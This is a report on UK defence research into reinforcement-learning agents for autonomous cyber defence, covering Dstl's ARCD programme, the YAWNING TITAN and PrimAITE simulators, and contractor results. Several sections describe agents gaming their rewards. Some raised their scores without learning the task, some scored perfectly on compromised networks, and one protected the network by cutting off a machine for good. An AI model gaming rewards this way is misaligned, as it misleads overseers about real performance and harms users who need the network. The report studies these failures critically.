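# Dstl's autonomous cyber defence research: YAWNING TITAN, PrimAITE and the CAGE challenges

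## What is Dstl trying to build, and why does it use reinforcement learning?

The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD). Since 2021 it has funded work on autonomous cyber defence, which is software that chooses and carries out responses to detected attacks, such as cutting an infected machine off from its network or restoring it from a clean copy. The main programme, Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), ran from 2021 to 2025. Its contractors trained much of this software by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. They did most of the training in simulated networks. Dstl has released two simulators, YAWNING TITAN and PrimAITE, as open source, and it takes part in the CAGE challenges, a series of public contests, with allied defence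 laboratories.

Warship engines, supply convoys and field headquarters all depend on networked computers, and the armed forces cannot post a cyber specialist beside each one. The defence company QinetiQ notes in *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) that there are too few specialists anyway. A specialist at a distant base can help only as far as the communications link allows, and an automated attack may be over before they have read the first alert. When Dstl published its research priorities in 2021, it announced about £75m over four years for cyber resilience, with a focus on unconventional IT and on systems short of bandwidth, power or space. It listed reinforcement learning among its interests.

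Dstl's *Automatic Jack* (2021), a requirement for a software supplier, states that ARCD was to produce "self-defending, self-recovering concepts" for military platforms, and that the key was agents that "respond to adversary activity on networks and systems without human intervention". Frazer-Nash, the engineering consultancy that commissioned the agents, described the goal as "Full Auto" cyber defence in its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter*.

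### Detection is not response

Most artificial intelligence in cyber security detects attacks and leaves the response to a person. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023), a joint report from the Alan Turing Institute and Georgetown University, uses a case from Ukraine to show that an attack can still do damage after it has been detected. On the eve of its invasion in February 2022, Russia released HermeticWiper, a program that deletes the software a computer needs to start. Engineers analysed it and published the signatures that identify it within hours, but it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month into the war.

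The MOD wrote this distinction into its funding rules. In 2021 and 2022, its Defence and Security Accelerator invited proposals for ARCD agents but excluded any that focused on detecting malicious activity. It offered up to £300,000 for a project of six to twelve months. Inventya's *Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) Intelligent Agents* preserves the text of the call. The agents had to work from incomplete or uncertain data, weigh the risks of each possible response and monitor for unintended consequences. They might have to run where computing power is scarce, and a human operator should be able to audit them.

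Security teams already automate some responses using commercial products that run playbooks, which are rules of the form "if this alert appears, take that action". Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) argues that playbooks scale badly and take no account of the mission. A rule that isolates a suspicious computer is sensible in an office, but it may do more harm than the intruder if the computer steers a ship through a narrow channel. Somebody has to foresee every such exception and write it down.

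Supervised learning, the usual alternative, needs many examples labelled with the right answer. For detecting attacks, researchers have network traffic labelled as hostile or harmless, and nearly all the large, good-quality cyber security datasets are of this kind. Hardly anyone has the records needed for learning how to respond to attacks, which would have to include the state of the network, the action the defender took, what happened next, and ideally what would have happened had the defender done something else.

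Reinforcement learning gets round the lack of data for supervised learning because the program generates its own experience. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't establish that trial and error will do better than well-written rules. Lohn and colleagues themselves mention the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a US contest in which computers attacked each other and defended themselves with no human involved, using almost no machine learning. Reinforcement learning also replaces the missing dataset with a simulator, and the agent may learn whatever the simulator gets wrong about networks or attackers.

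### How a defender learns by trial and error

Take an invented network of three machines on a ship: a laptop, a file server and the controller of the main engine. A simulated attacker, the *red agent*, starts on the laptop and tries to reach the controller. The *blue agent* is the defender. *Green agents* stand in for the crew, who log in, open files and now and then set off a false alarm. One complete run of the scenario is an *episode*, in this case 20 steps long. At each step the blue agent goes through the same loop:

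1. It receives the current alerts from the three machines.
2. It picks one of seven actions: wait, isolate one of the three machines, or restore one of them.
3. The simulator works out what the red and green agents do in the meantime and returns a reward. Say this is −1 for every machine out of service during the step, and −10 if the red agent holds the engine controller.
4. The next step begins, with new alerts.

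The agent's *policy* is the rule that turns alerts into actions. It is usually a neural network that takes in the alerts and outputs a probability for each of the seven actions. At first the choices are more or less random. Over thousands of episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward, $E[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

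Suppose an alert appears on the laptop at step 3. Restoring the laptop takes it out of service for one step and loses the blue agent 1 point. If the alert is genuine, the blue agent does nothing for the rest of the episode and the attacker takes the engine controller at step 8, the agent loses 130 points over the remaining 13 steps (with $\gamma$ at 1). So even if 99 alerts in 100 are false, waiting loses 1.3 points on average and restoring loses 1, and the best policy restores the laptop at every alert. If the penalty for losing the engine controller were halved, waiting would lose only 0.65 points on average, and the best policy would ignore the alert. Both rules follow from the numbers in the reward, without anyone writing them, so the choice of reward matters a great deal in this field, and how much a high score means depends on the reward used.

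ARCD's contractors and others in the field use the *Proximal Policy Optimisation* (PPO) algorithm more than any other. It typically trains a second neural network, the critic, to predict how much reward is still to come. PPO makes an action more probable when it turns out better than the critic predicted, and less probable when it turns out worse. Its distinguishing feature is a limit on how far it follows any one batch of experience, which guards against a few lucky episodes ruining a working policy. With a common setting of 20%, if an action with a probability of 0.30 turns out better than predicted, raising its probability past 0.36 earns no further credit in that update.

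### Why real networks are harder

A network defender can't see everything that is happening, unlike a chess or Go player, who sees the whole board. The blue agent on the ship receives alerts, but the red agent may have taken the server without setting one off, and a green agent may have set one off by mistyping a password. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The latest alerts are often not enough to act on, so the agent needs some memory of what came before.

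Reward can also be *sparse*. A commander cares about whether the ship completed its task, and that produces a single number at the end of an episode. If the number is bad, it is hard to tell which of the 20 actions was to blame. Real attacks make this harder because they involve short bursts of activity between long stretches when nothing is wrong. Designers can add intermediate rewards, such as the −1 for each machine out of service. These speed up learning, but the agent may get better at collecting them without getting better at protecting the mission.

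The last difficulty is the number of possible actions. On the three-machine ship, each additional machine adds only two, "isolate" and "restore", but real machines offer far more. Lohn and colleagues calculate that ten computers, each with ten programs that each have ten security settings, give 1,000 possible actions, compared with at most 361 legal moves in Go. The second CAGE challenge hid nearly all such detail and still had 158 defensive actions across 13 computers.

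They describe this growth as exponential, but only the number of combinations grows that way. The number of single actions grows in proportion to the number of machines. If every machine is either clean, infected or isolated, three machines can be in 27 joint states, 13 machines in about 1.6 million, and 100 machines in about 5 × 10⁴⁷. No agent can try that many, so it has to generalise from the few it encounters.

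An agent can learn to choose from a long list of actions. The one that beat expert players at the video game Dota 2 chose among up to about 80,000. Still, Lohn and colleagues expect that defending a whole network will take many separate agents, each with a narrower job, which share information. Several ARCD projects used this approach, known as *multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It also suits the way organisations run large networks, where permissions and internal boundaries keep any single program from controlling everything. A single defender with that much control would also be a valuable target for an attacker.

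### How Dstl organised the programme

According to QinetiQ's programme page, Dstl split ARCD into two tracks. In Track 1, Frazer-Nash commissioned agents from a wide range of suppliers. In Track 2, QinetiQ and its partner QTSL built the environments, including PrimAITE, for training and demonstrating agents, and evaluated their performance. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, ran a third part of the programme, the AI for Cyber Defence research centre, led by Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks. The centre worked across both tracks, researching new learning methods, checking the environments and looking for hidden weaknesses in trained models.

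Keeping the testers apart from the suppliers was a sensible precaution, but the testers were not completely independent, because QinetiQ also supplied training environments for agents that it later assessed.

Track 1 had three streams. High Risk and Disruptive Options funded early, speculative ideas. Informed Cyber Sensing worked to build a picture of the network and the attacker's intentions. AI Decision Making developed the agents that respond and moved them into more realistic settings. According to Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2023), the consultancy had placed 61 tasks and committed over £15m by October 2023. Near the end of the programme, the reported totals were more than 100 tasks and more than £20m of research, including just under £10m committed to 33 decision-making projects.

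That works out at roughly £200,000 a task, so ARCD was mostly a large collection of small studies, many lasting only months. The £20m appears to cover only Track 1, excluding QinetiQ's work and the Turing centre. The dates and subject matter suggest that the money came from the £75m Dstl had announced for cyber resilience. If so, Track 1 accounted for more than a quarter of it.

Dstl was a developer as well as a customer. It blacked out most of the description of Automatic Jack before publishing the requirement, but Frazer-Nash later identified the tool as a red agent trained by reinforcement learning. In the month it published the requirement, Dstl also sought programmers to work on the CAGE simulator (Dstl, *Python Developers to Support the Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) Project*, 2021).

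Published accounts differ on how long the ARCD project lasted. In October 2021 Dstl wrote that the project had funding for four years, but Frazer-Nash has since dated it from March 2022 to March 2025, which is three. They are probably timing different things. Dstl's project seems to have covered the four financial years from April 2021 to March 2025, and Frazer-Nash held a three-year, firm-price contract for the last three. The 2023 newsletter fits this reading because it put the project in "year three" of four, which works only if year one began in 2021, and gave May 2022 as the start of Track 1. Frazer-Nash later referred to "our four-year contract", which doesn't fit and is probably a slip.

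### What came next

In July 2025 Dstl gave Frazer-Nash a new two-year contract, Autonomous Defensive Cyber. Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) gives the purpose as maturing research into cyber situational awareness, meaning an up-to-date picture of the network and the threats to it, for human users or for future teams of humans and AI. The programme lead, Steve Little, had run the sensing stream of ARCD, and Frazer-Nash had already reported that several of that stream's tools could help today's human defenders, with trials under way or planned across the MOD. Dstl chose to stress informing people rather than "Full Auto", but the contract is also meant to turn ARCD concepts into operational capability, so Dstl has not necessarily given up on agents that act alone.

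GCHQ, the signals intelligence and cyber security agency, has a much larger plan. On 27 May 2026 its director, Anne Keast-Butler, said the agency had drawn up a "blueprint for a new national cyber defence capability" built on AI agents working at machine speed. Her speech, published in full in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), contains no deadline and no mention of Dstl or ARCD. The five-year target for having the system running comes from press coverage such as Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*.

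In July the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, set out more of the design under the name Cyber Shield. Muncaster (2026), in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, reports that red agents will look for weaknesses and blue agents will defend in real time, with each organisation controlling the agents on its own systems. ARCD focused on military platforms, whereas Cyber Shield is due to start with government departments and operators of critical infrastructure. The NCSC says the project needs help from frontier AI companies and acknowledges that it "faces significant delivery challenges". It also requires AI that is reliable and explainable enough for defenders to use with confidence on live systems.

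## How do YAWNING TITAN and PrimAITE simulate a network under attack?

Training an agent involves thousands of mistakes that nobody can allow on a working military network, so Dstl and its contractors built simulators at several levels of detail. Two are public. YAWNING TITAN represents a network as nodes joined by connections, and PrimAITE (Primary-level AI Training Environment) adds much of the traffic between the nodes. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, call YAWNING TITAN "reception-level" (reception is the first year of school in England).

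### A network of dots and lines

Dstl released YAWNING TITAN on 20 July 2022 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change it. In November 2025, the official project page, Dstl's *YAWNING-TITAN* (2022), had no archive notice. It still listed development through ARCD as planned, although ARCD had ended that March, and it directed readers to PrimAITE.

*Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022) describes YAWNING TITAN's network as a graph in which each node is a machine and each edge joins two machines that can communicate. A node has a vulnerability score between 0 and 1, a flag for whether it is isolated, and two flags for compromise, one for whether it is actually compromised and one for whether the defender has noticed. A researcher can mimic imperfect detection by showing the defender, called the blue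 agent, only what it has noticed. Nodes have no operating system, passwords or files.

The red agent follows fixed rules and does not learn. It gets in through designated entry nodes and can then attack any neighbour of a node it holds. If its skill is $s$ and the target's vulnerability is $v$, the strength of an ordinary attack is

$$a = \frac{100\,s^2}{s + (1 - v)}$$

The simulator draws a random number between 0 and 100, and the attack succeeds if $a$ is at least as large, so $a$ is the percentage chance of success. A red agent with a skill of 0.25 has a 25% chance against the most vulnerable node and about 8% when $v$ is 0.5. The chance is still 5% when $v$ is 0, so hardening a node slows this agent but never stops it. Researchers can also give the red agent an attack that always works.

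The blue agent can reduce a node's vulnerability, scan for hidden intrusions, remove the attacker from a node, restore a node to its starting state, isolate it, reconnect it, or add a decoy. In each step, the red agent acts first and the blue agent second. Users set nearly everything else in a configuration file, including the network layout, the available actions, the attacker's skill and the conditions for winning.

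The reward is adjustable too. *Defending the unknown* (Acuto, Maskell and D., 2023), a study from the University of Liverpool and the Alan Turing Institute, used typical values. The defending agent loses 10 points for isolating a node, 8 for adding a decoy and 1 for restoring a node, and gains 0.5 for doing nothing. Winning the game adds 100 points and losing deducts 100.

### Five machines, twenty steps

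In an invented example, a network has five machines. A is connected to B, B to C and D, and D to E. The red agent attacks the network and can enter only at A, and each attack has a one in four chance of success. It wins if it holds four machines, the 80% threshold in the Liverpool study. The blue agent wins if it survives 20 steps. In this example, the blue agent detects every compromise at once, and the study's smaller bonuses and penalties don't apply.

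The first three attacks fail, and the blue agent earns 0.5 points a step for waiting. At step 4 the attacker takes A. The blue agent now has three plausible policies:

- **Keep waiting.** The attacker needs four successes in 20 attempts. A defender that never acts loses about 77% of episodes.
- **Restore A whenever it falls.** This happens about five times an episode. The agent collects 100 points for winning and 7.5 for the 15 quiet steps, and pays 5 for the restores, which makes 102.5.
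- **Isolate A and leave it isolated.** The agent pays 10 points once, and the attacker can get no further. With 100 for winning and 9.5 for the other 19 steps, the total is 99.5.

Restoring scores 3 points more, so a well-trained agent will restore. But the Liverpool episodes ran for up to 500 steps. Over 500 steps, restoring A about 125 times leaves a total of 162.5 points, while isolating it once leaves 339.5, so the best policy is to isolate A at the first sign of trouble and never reconnect it. Isolating becomes the better choice at an episode length of 28 steps. If the penalty for isolation were 1 point instead of 10, that would happen at 4 steps.

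The attacker and the penalties are the same in both cases. These penalties apply to isolating a machine but not to how long it stays cut off, and YAWNING TITAN doesn't simulate users whose work would stop.

A related problem in Acuto and colleagues' results is that the score alone doesn't show whether the defence held. Scores were lower on large networks partly because the games lasted longer, so the blue agent lost more points by taking defensive actions, yet it won many of those games. On small networks, repairing machines could earn the agent many points even in a game it went on to lose.

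### Does the choice of algorithm matter?

Andrew and colleagues used the new simulator to test causal Bayesian optimisation, an alternative to reinforcement learning that uses a diagram of cause and effect to search for the best settings of a few controls. Their network had ten machines, one of them a high-value target, and an episode lasted at most 25 steps. The controls were the probability of restoring a machine and the probability of isolating one. After collecting data from ten simulated networks, the team gave each method 50 trials to minimise a combined penalty for compromised machines and defensive actions in the last three steps.

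The causal methods found good settings faster and more consistently than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. A version that also modelled how causes change over time generally did no better than the simpler causal one. The team trained a PPO agent for comparison, which took longer and ended far from the best solution, but its performance varied widely and they call the comparison inconclusive. The causal methods also had a large advantage because they started with a correct diagram of the game, whose rules the researchers had set. The team warns that a diagram of a real network can become unmanageably large.

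The Liverpool group compared PPO with two other common reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, on networks of 18, 50 and 100 machines. At the end of training, all three scored between about −100 and −130 on the smallest network. PPO stayed in that range on the larger networks, but on 100 machines DQN fell to between −400 and −476 and A2C to −547 or worse. When the group evaluated the trained agents, PPO's average on 100 machines dropped to around −2,000 and DQN did better, so the results give little guidance on which algorithm to use.

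They also moved agents trained on artificial networks to three realistic ones, taken from part of an existing computer network, and reported "minimal loss of performance", which is hard to reconcile with their figures. The DQN agent scored about −300 on its 60-machine training network and close to −1,000 on the realistic one. The PPO agent's score improved, from about −4,500 on its 55-machine training network, hardly better than random, to about −1,500 on the realistic one. The layouts were very different, with 901 connections in the 60-machine training network and 62 in its realistic counterpart, so the change in score reflects both the agent's ability to adapt and the difficulty of the new network. The safer conclusion is that the agents still beat random choice on layouts they had never seen.

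### Coping with a network that changes

Each of those agents could work only on computer networks of the size it had trained on. A standard neural network takes in a list of fixed length, in which each position describes a particular machine. Adding a machine makes the list too long, and rearranging the machines changes which machine each position describes.

In *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024) treated each machine as a separate entity. The same small neural network encodes every machine's vulnerability and compromise status. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, then relates the machines to one another, and the agent picks an action and a machine to apply it to. The design doesn't depend on the number or order of the machines.

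The team trained entity-based and standard agents with PPO on networks of 10, 20 and 40 machines, using either a fixed layout or a new one for every episode. The reward at each step was the share of machines not compromised, so a perfect 100-step episode scored 100. The standard agents learned well on a fixed layout but struggled when it changed every episode. The entity-based agents scored close to the maximum in both cases.

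The team then tested three entity-based agents on 1,000 random networks of each size. On 40 machines, the agents trained on 10 and 40 machines performed almost identically, scoring 97.59 and 97.60. The agent trained on 20 scored 95.50, which Symes Thompson and colleagues describe as slightly lower. But the reward is a percentage, so that gap means an average of 1.8 compromised machines instead of 0.96, nearly twice as many. The agent trained on 40 machines averaged 92.85 on networks of 10, but its worst episode scored 16.

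The agents could see the true state of every machine but not the connections between them. Their policy took no direct account of the network's layout, but it still worked on new layouts against an attacker that picked its targets at random. An attacker heading for one particular server would be a harder test. The team says the result needs checking in more complex simulators and on other kinds of network.

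### A perfect score on a compromised network

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, found a flaw in how such simulators calculate rewards. In each step, the attacker (red agent) moves first, then the defender (blue agent), and the simulator calculates the reward at the end. If the attacker takes a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the reward is the same as if nothing had happened. The team therefore counted the largest number of machines compromised at any point in a step. Some of their defending agents scored a perfect 100 by the usual measure even though the attacker took a machine in nine steps out of ten.

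They then compared five reward functions in YAWNING TITAN, on networks of 2 to 50 machines connected in a line, against an attacker that struck in 90% of steps and never failed. Two were *dense*, meaning they gave the agent feedback at almost every step. Both deducted a point for each compromised machine, and one also penalised actions. The other three were sparse. One gave a point only when no machine was compromised, one deducted a point only when all were, and one did both. The team repeated the training 25 times for each combination of reward function, network size and turn order.

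| Reward | Compromised machines, average over all sizes and turn orders | Compromised machines, 50-machine network, attacker first | Runs out of 25 that reached the optimum, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if none compromised, −1 if all are | 2.0 | 0.9 | 25 |
| +1 if none compromised | 2.7 | 0.9 | 25 |
| −1 per compromised machine, plus action costs | 6.2 | 10.1 | 0 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.3 | 12.5 | 0 |
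| −1 if all compromised | 10.3 | 22.8 | 0 |

These are the results for PPO with a decoy action available. With DQN, the two rewards that gave points for a clean network also did better than the others. Punishing only total defeat worked badly because a defender receives the penalty less often as it improves, and so has less to learn from. Rewarding a clean network avoids this, since every episode begins with one.

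Turn order mattered as much as the reward. When the order was random, the attacker could sometimes move twice in a row, and even a defender trained with the best reward left an average of 18 out of 50 machines compromised. This figure is more relevant because real attackers don't take turns.

Bates and colleagues also report that sparse rewards make agents less likely to take actions with downsides, such as restoring a machine, even without an explicit penalty. Their YAWNING TITAN results don't support this for the standard turn order, in which the agents with the best scores restored a machine in all 100 steps and the agents penalised for their actions did so in 81. The supporting evidence comes from a cleaned-up version of the second CAGE challenge, where the results are mixed. The agent rewarded for a clean network restored machines less often and kept the attacker out of most of the servers,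 but the attacker disrupted the key operational server 0.28 times an episode, against 0.03 with the standard reward. Which agent is better depends on how much that server matters, so counting compromised machines isn't enough to compare them.

### What PrimAITE adds

PrimAITE represents what a YAWNING TITAN node lacks. QinetiQ lists connections, IP addresses, ports, traffic loads, operating systems and services. *Using Quantum Solved Deep Boltzmann Machines to Increase the Data Efficiency of RL Agents* (2024), an ARCD study of agents trained in PrimAITE, adds firewall rules and green agents to the list. It describes a red agent that can attack either by changing a machine's state or by stopping the green agents' traffic.

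This gives the blue agent more precise options. If an infected laptop is flooding a database server, the blue agent in YAWNING TITAN can isolate either machine. In PrimAITE, it can also add a firewall rule that blocks traffic from the laptop to the database's port and leaves other machines connected.

The reward can also depend on whether the mission's traffic gets through. In the five-machine example, suppose the blue agent lost a point for every step in which A could not do its job. Over 500 steps, the agent would lose nearly 500 more points if it isolated A and about 125 more if it restored A whenever A was compromised, so restoring would again be the better policy.

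The versions of PrimAITE differ enough that a result is hard to interpret without a version number. When QinetiQ publicised the open-source release in February 2024, version 2.0.0 was on GitHub and more than 20 projects were using PrimAITE. In version 2, a designer writes down the mission's traffic as *information exchange requirements*, which specify which machine must reach which other machine, over what protocol, when, and how important the exchange is. The blue agent receives a larger penalty for blocking an important exchange than for blocking a minor one. Users and attackers follow scripts, called patterns of life, that set what happens on each machine and when.

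QinetiQ rebuilt PrimAITE for version 3.0, delivered in spring 2024. This version simulates individual data packets, so firewall rules work by blocking packets. It also allows several agents at once, each with its own observations, actions and reward. By February 2026 the official repository had reached version 4.0.0. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) cites version 4.0.0 but describes the information exchange requirements and scripts of version 2.

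Scores could still be misleading in PrimAITE, despite its greater detail. The consultancy Decision Lab spent five months building DECIDE, a tool for judging how well agents have trained. According to Frazer-Nash, DECIDE identified agents whose average reward rose during training although they were not learning to complete their task. Decision Lab also changed the simulator significantly, including by making the red agent less predictable, and then successfully trained a defender. Frazer-Nash's summary contains no figures, so it is unclear how common the failure was. A plausible explanation is that agents could collect points by learning a predictable attacker's routine.

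### What a simulator needs, and where it misleads

The paper by Hicks and colleagues came out of a workshop in November 2025 with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. It is based on expert judgement rather than an experiment, but several of its authors had spent years working with these simulators. Hicks and colleagues divide the sim-to-real gap, the change in performance when an agent moves to real systems, into two parts. The *virtualisation gap* is the difference between the simulated machines, users and attackers and the real ones. The *modelling gap* comes from how the designer turns a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards, and it could cause an agent to fail even if it was trained on a perfect copy of the network.

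Some of what an agent observes may not exist outside the simulator. The workshop's term for this is "magic" observations. One example is a flag that shows with certainty whether a machine is compromised, when a real defender has only logs and alerts. The agents in both the entity-based and reward studies had such a flag.

YAWNING TITAN also simplifies time by making every action take exactly one step, whether it scans the network or rebuilds a machine. On a real network, actions take from seconds to many minutes, and the attacker carries on in the meantime. Some intruders also wait for months before they act, and training on 100-step episodes doesn't reward an agent for preparing for them.

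The simulated attackers and users affect what an agent learns as much as the simulated machines do. An agent trained against only one fixed attacker tends to fail against others, and one trained without users on the network may learn to defend it by making it unusable, as the agent that unplugged A did.

PrimAITE represents ports and services but does not run the software behind them. A simulated attack works if the scenario allows it to, and a restored machine always comes back as the simulator's programmers expected. ARCD had two further environments, Imaginary Yak and PalisAIDE, which run real software on virtual machines.

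Hicks and colleagues advise caution about building medium-fidelity simulators, because these can be needlessly complex and still fail to behave like the real network. They don't name PrimAITE, but it is more detailed than YAWNING TITAN and less realistic than environments that run real software.

YAWNING TITAN's crudeness, on the other hand, means it needs little computing power. Andrew and colleagues' PPO agent reached its best solution within a couple of minutes. Bates and colleagues needed 1,875 training runs for each algorithm and set of actions. Their whole project, including the CAGE experiments, took about 1,478 processor-days, and repeating it with real operating systems would be impractical. Their game was also simple enough for them to calculate the best possible score, so they could tell whether an agent had found the best defence or just a better one than its rivals. Nobody knows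 the best possible score in PrimAITE, let alone on a real network.

Hicks and colleagues recommend starting with the smallest problem that preserves the decisions a real defender faces, then adding detail in stages. Designers should also check a simplified simulator against emulated or real machines, to see whether the same action in the same situation produces the same alerts and effects.

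## What did the programme's agents achieve, and did they work outside simulation?

ARCD's agents ran outside simulation. One blocked an attack on a physical testbed, and contractors later installed others on a drone and on Dstl's copy of a warship's control system. But nearly all the published performance figures come from simulators, and the accounts of the equipment trials include no success rates.

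In August 2024, Frazer-Nash, Dstl and their suppliers presented six of the more mature projects at Black Hat USA, a security conference. Most of the later results come from the newsletter that Frazer-Nash published shortly before ARCD ended. Both summaries came from people who had done or managed the work, and they often gave a headline figure without the supporting data.

### Results in simulation

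Applied Data Science Partners (ADSP), a London company, tested a PPO agent in PrimAITE against a simple denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a network or service. The agent's average reward was higher than a random defender's in every case. In about half of cases, it also beat a set of rules written with a security expert who had more than ten years' experience. That is a roughly even result, although Frazer-Nash describes the project as ARCD's first known demonstration of a machine learning defender outperforming an expert's rules.

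The PPO agent was easier to maintain than the rules. When QinetiQ added defensive actions to PrimAITE, the agent quickly reached near-perfect performance, while the team judged that rewriting the rules would take too much effort. The agent also adapted to an accidental error in the network's configuration that the rules missed.

The engineering company BMT worked with ADSP on a ship's platform management system, the network through which a crew controls machinery. Their simulator covered propulsion and chilled water. The attacker either spread at random or headed for a particular target, and the defenders could contain an infection, remove it or restore a machine. A single agent rarely won an episode, but teams of agents, each with a restricted view of the network, won more than 95% of the time while receiving only 75% of the alerts. The teams still found successful policies when half their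 actions failed. In one team, one agent came to specialise in containing infections and another in removing them.

Most ARCD projects had trained on five or fewer network layouts or attackers, and their agents learned the peculiarities of those few cases. The company Trustworthy AI used GPT-4 to generate 80 synthetic military networks, which security specialists checked for realism. It set aside 60 for training and 20 for testing. In a preliminary comparison, agents trained on 20 networks did better on the unseen ones than agents trained on five, which did better than agents trained on one. However, all 80 networks came from the same generator, so the test shows only that the agents could handle new networks similar to those they had trained on. A real headquarters network might differ from all of them.

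The Smith Institute, a mathematics consultancy, tried to make agents transferable between networks by having neighbouring agents share their beliefs about an attack. Agents trained on a nine-machine network won 93.5% of episodes on a different nine-machine network, compared with 94.4% for agents trained on that second network. On a 50-machine network they won 88.4%. The institute obtained these early figures in YAWNING TITAN, not the more detailed PrimAITE, and the 2024 presentation called for further work to confirm them.

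Cambridge Consultants trained a team of agents to protect a military convoy in which automated trucks follow a crewed leader. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues describe an attack that sends the leader false GPS positions. The agents have to block the false messages and then reset the navigation unit, because its noise filter may otherwise reject the correct position as too far from the false one. In simulation, the agents stopped the attack and got the convoy back on course. For an earlier scenario involving a false fire alarm, the published results compared the trained agents with agents that acted at random.

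### Alternatives to PPO

Advai, a company that tests AI systems, built an agent that tracks its uncertainty about the network and recommends actions to a human. In a 35-machine version of PrimAITE with up to 118 attacks an episode, its average reward was 22 times that of a PPO agent. The ratio is hard to interpret without the two scores, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Both agents also had little training, and Frazer-Nash acknowledges that PPO needs many more episodes to reach a good policy. The test is therefore evidence that Advai's agent learns quickly, which matters when simulation takes a lot of computing, but it doesn't show which agent would be better after full training.

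Tulpa, another supplier, replaced the trained policy with a team of large language models. Separate models read the logs, detected attacks, predicted the attacker's next move, criticised proposals, chose actions and represented ordinary users. The team scored −125.4 on average, against −273 for a reinforcement learning agent, where a score nearer zero is better. But the models often chose unpredictable or inappropriate actions, and sometimes chose ones that did not exist. This matters despite the better average, because a single bad action could shut down a ship's engines. Tulpa suspected that repeated words in a prompt, or a word's position in it, were biasing the models. Teams that periodically lost a member did better, perhaps because this reduced the bias.

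ADSP gave GPT-4 a written description of each situation and no training in cyber defence. GPT-4 won 90% of episodes in the ship simulator and all of them in PrimAITE. Because a general-purpose model from 2023 could win every PrimAITE episode without practice, a trained agent's victory in the same scenario is weak evidence that it has learned anything difficult. ADSP also found that GPT-4's success in altered scenarios depended on whether its existing knowledge still applied.

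### From simulator to equipment

The company Exalens built the Virtual Incident Response Analyst (VIRA) to give "first aid" to equipment whose operator has no cyber training. It can act alone or recommend an action, as a stopgap until a specialist can make a full repair. Exalens trained it in a simplified simulation and then put it on a network of servers, laptops, sensors and a small mobile robot.

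During a real attack on this testbed, VIRA responded to three stages: the attacker's software contacting its controller, a scan of the network, and repeated attempts to guess a password. Each time it blocked specific traffic from the offending machine and left the rest of the network connected. The researchers judged all three responses suitable and comparable to a human defender's. This is good evidence that an agent trained in simulation can read real alerts and carry out real actions, but three chosen examples can't show how often it fails.

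Exalens and Frazer-Nash next installed VIRA on a drone from Dstl's counter-terrorism research. Frazer-Nash reports that the first field trials "showed successful integration for cyber responses", with more tests due in January 2025. It does not say how many attacks the trials included, what proportion were stopped or how the drone's flight was affected.

The naval work moved from BMT's simulator to Dstl's physical copy of a Royal Navy platform management system at Porton Down. Dstl wrote a layer of software between the agents and the equipment to reduce the sim-to-real gap. Any result therefore depends on both the agents and this layer, and a different ship would probably need its own version of the layer.

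In the newsletter, the contractors said they believed this was a world first for military industrial control systems. By May 2025, Frazer-Nash was calling it "a world-first demonstration" without the qualification. Neither account lists the attacks the agents faced or gives the number they stopped, possibly because the work was classified.

### Measuring harm as well as protection

The *Demonstration Agent* had the most thorough published evaluation method. ADSP, BMT and Frazer-Nash trained several agents in PrimAITE. QinetiQ assessed them, then moved the best one to PalisAIDE, a range of virtual machines hosted in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Both environments represented a military communications network with several kinds of user and two types of attacker.

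QinetiQ scored the agents by *mission success criteria*, which measure how far the network's users achieve four objectives, some military and some specific to the network. The evaluators measured success with no attack and no defender, then under attack, and then with the defender trying to recover the network. They also ran the defender with no attack to see what harm it did by itself.

An invented example shows why the last test matters. Suppose 98% of supply requests arrive on time on a quiet day and 60% on a day with an attack. A defender raises the attack-day figure to 90%, but its false alarms cut the quiet-day figure to 93%. If attacks come on one day in ten, average success falls from 94.2% to 92.7%, so the network is better off without the defender. The defender becomes worthwhile only if attacks come on more than one day in seven, because it gains 30 points on those days and loses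 5 on the others.

QinetiQ found sim-to-real gaps in how the two environments were configured, and concluded that more varied training could make agents more robust. It published no scores from either environment, so the size of any drop in performance is unknown. The configuration mismatch would also make a drop harder to explain, because it could come partly from the evaluators' set-up and partly from the agent.

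An earlier ADSP project had moved agents from PrimAITE to Imaginary Yak, the other ARCD environment that runs real software. Frazer-Nash calls the transfer a milestone but again gives no performance figures.

### How demanding were the tests?

Random defenders are easy to beat because they isolate and reset healthy machines, and can do worse than a defender that does nothing. Beating a random defender therefore shows only that an agent has learned to avoid some bad actions. The expert's rules in PrimAITE were a better comparison, but they were one set of rules for one simple attack.

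The networks were also small. In August 2024, the researchers said that the largest network their trained agents had successfully defended had about 20 machines, and that real networks could have hundreds or thousands. They evidently left out the Smith Institute's 50-machine result, which was still unconfirmed. Frazer-Nash says that Advai's agents can defend thousands of machines, but the largest test it describes had 35.

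A more serious weakness is that the agents received cleaner alerts than a real defender would. The ship study hid a quarter of the genuine alerts, which tests whether a team can cope with missing information. False alarms instead push an agent towards disrupting healthy machines, and the researchers listed them among the things projects still had to add.

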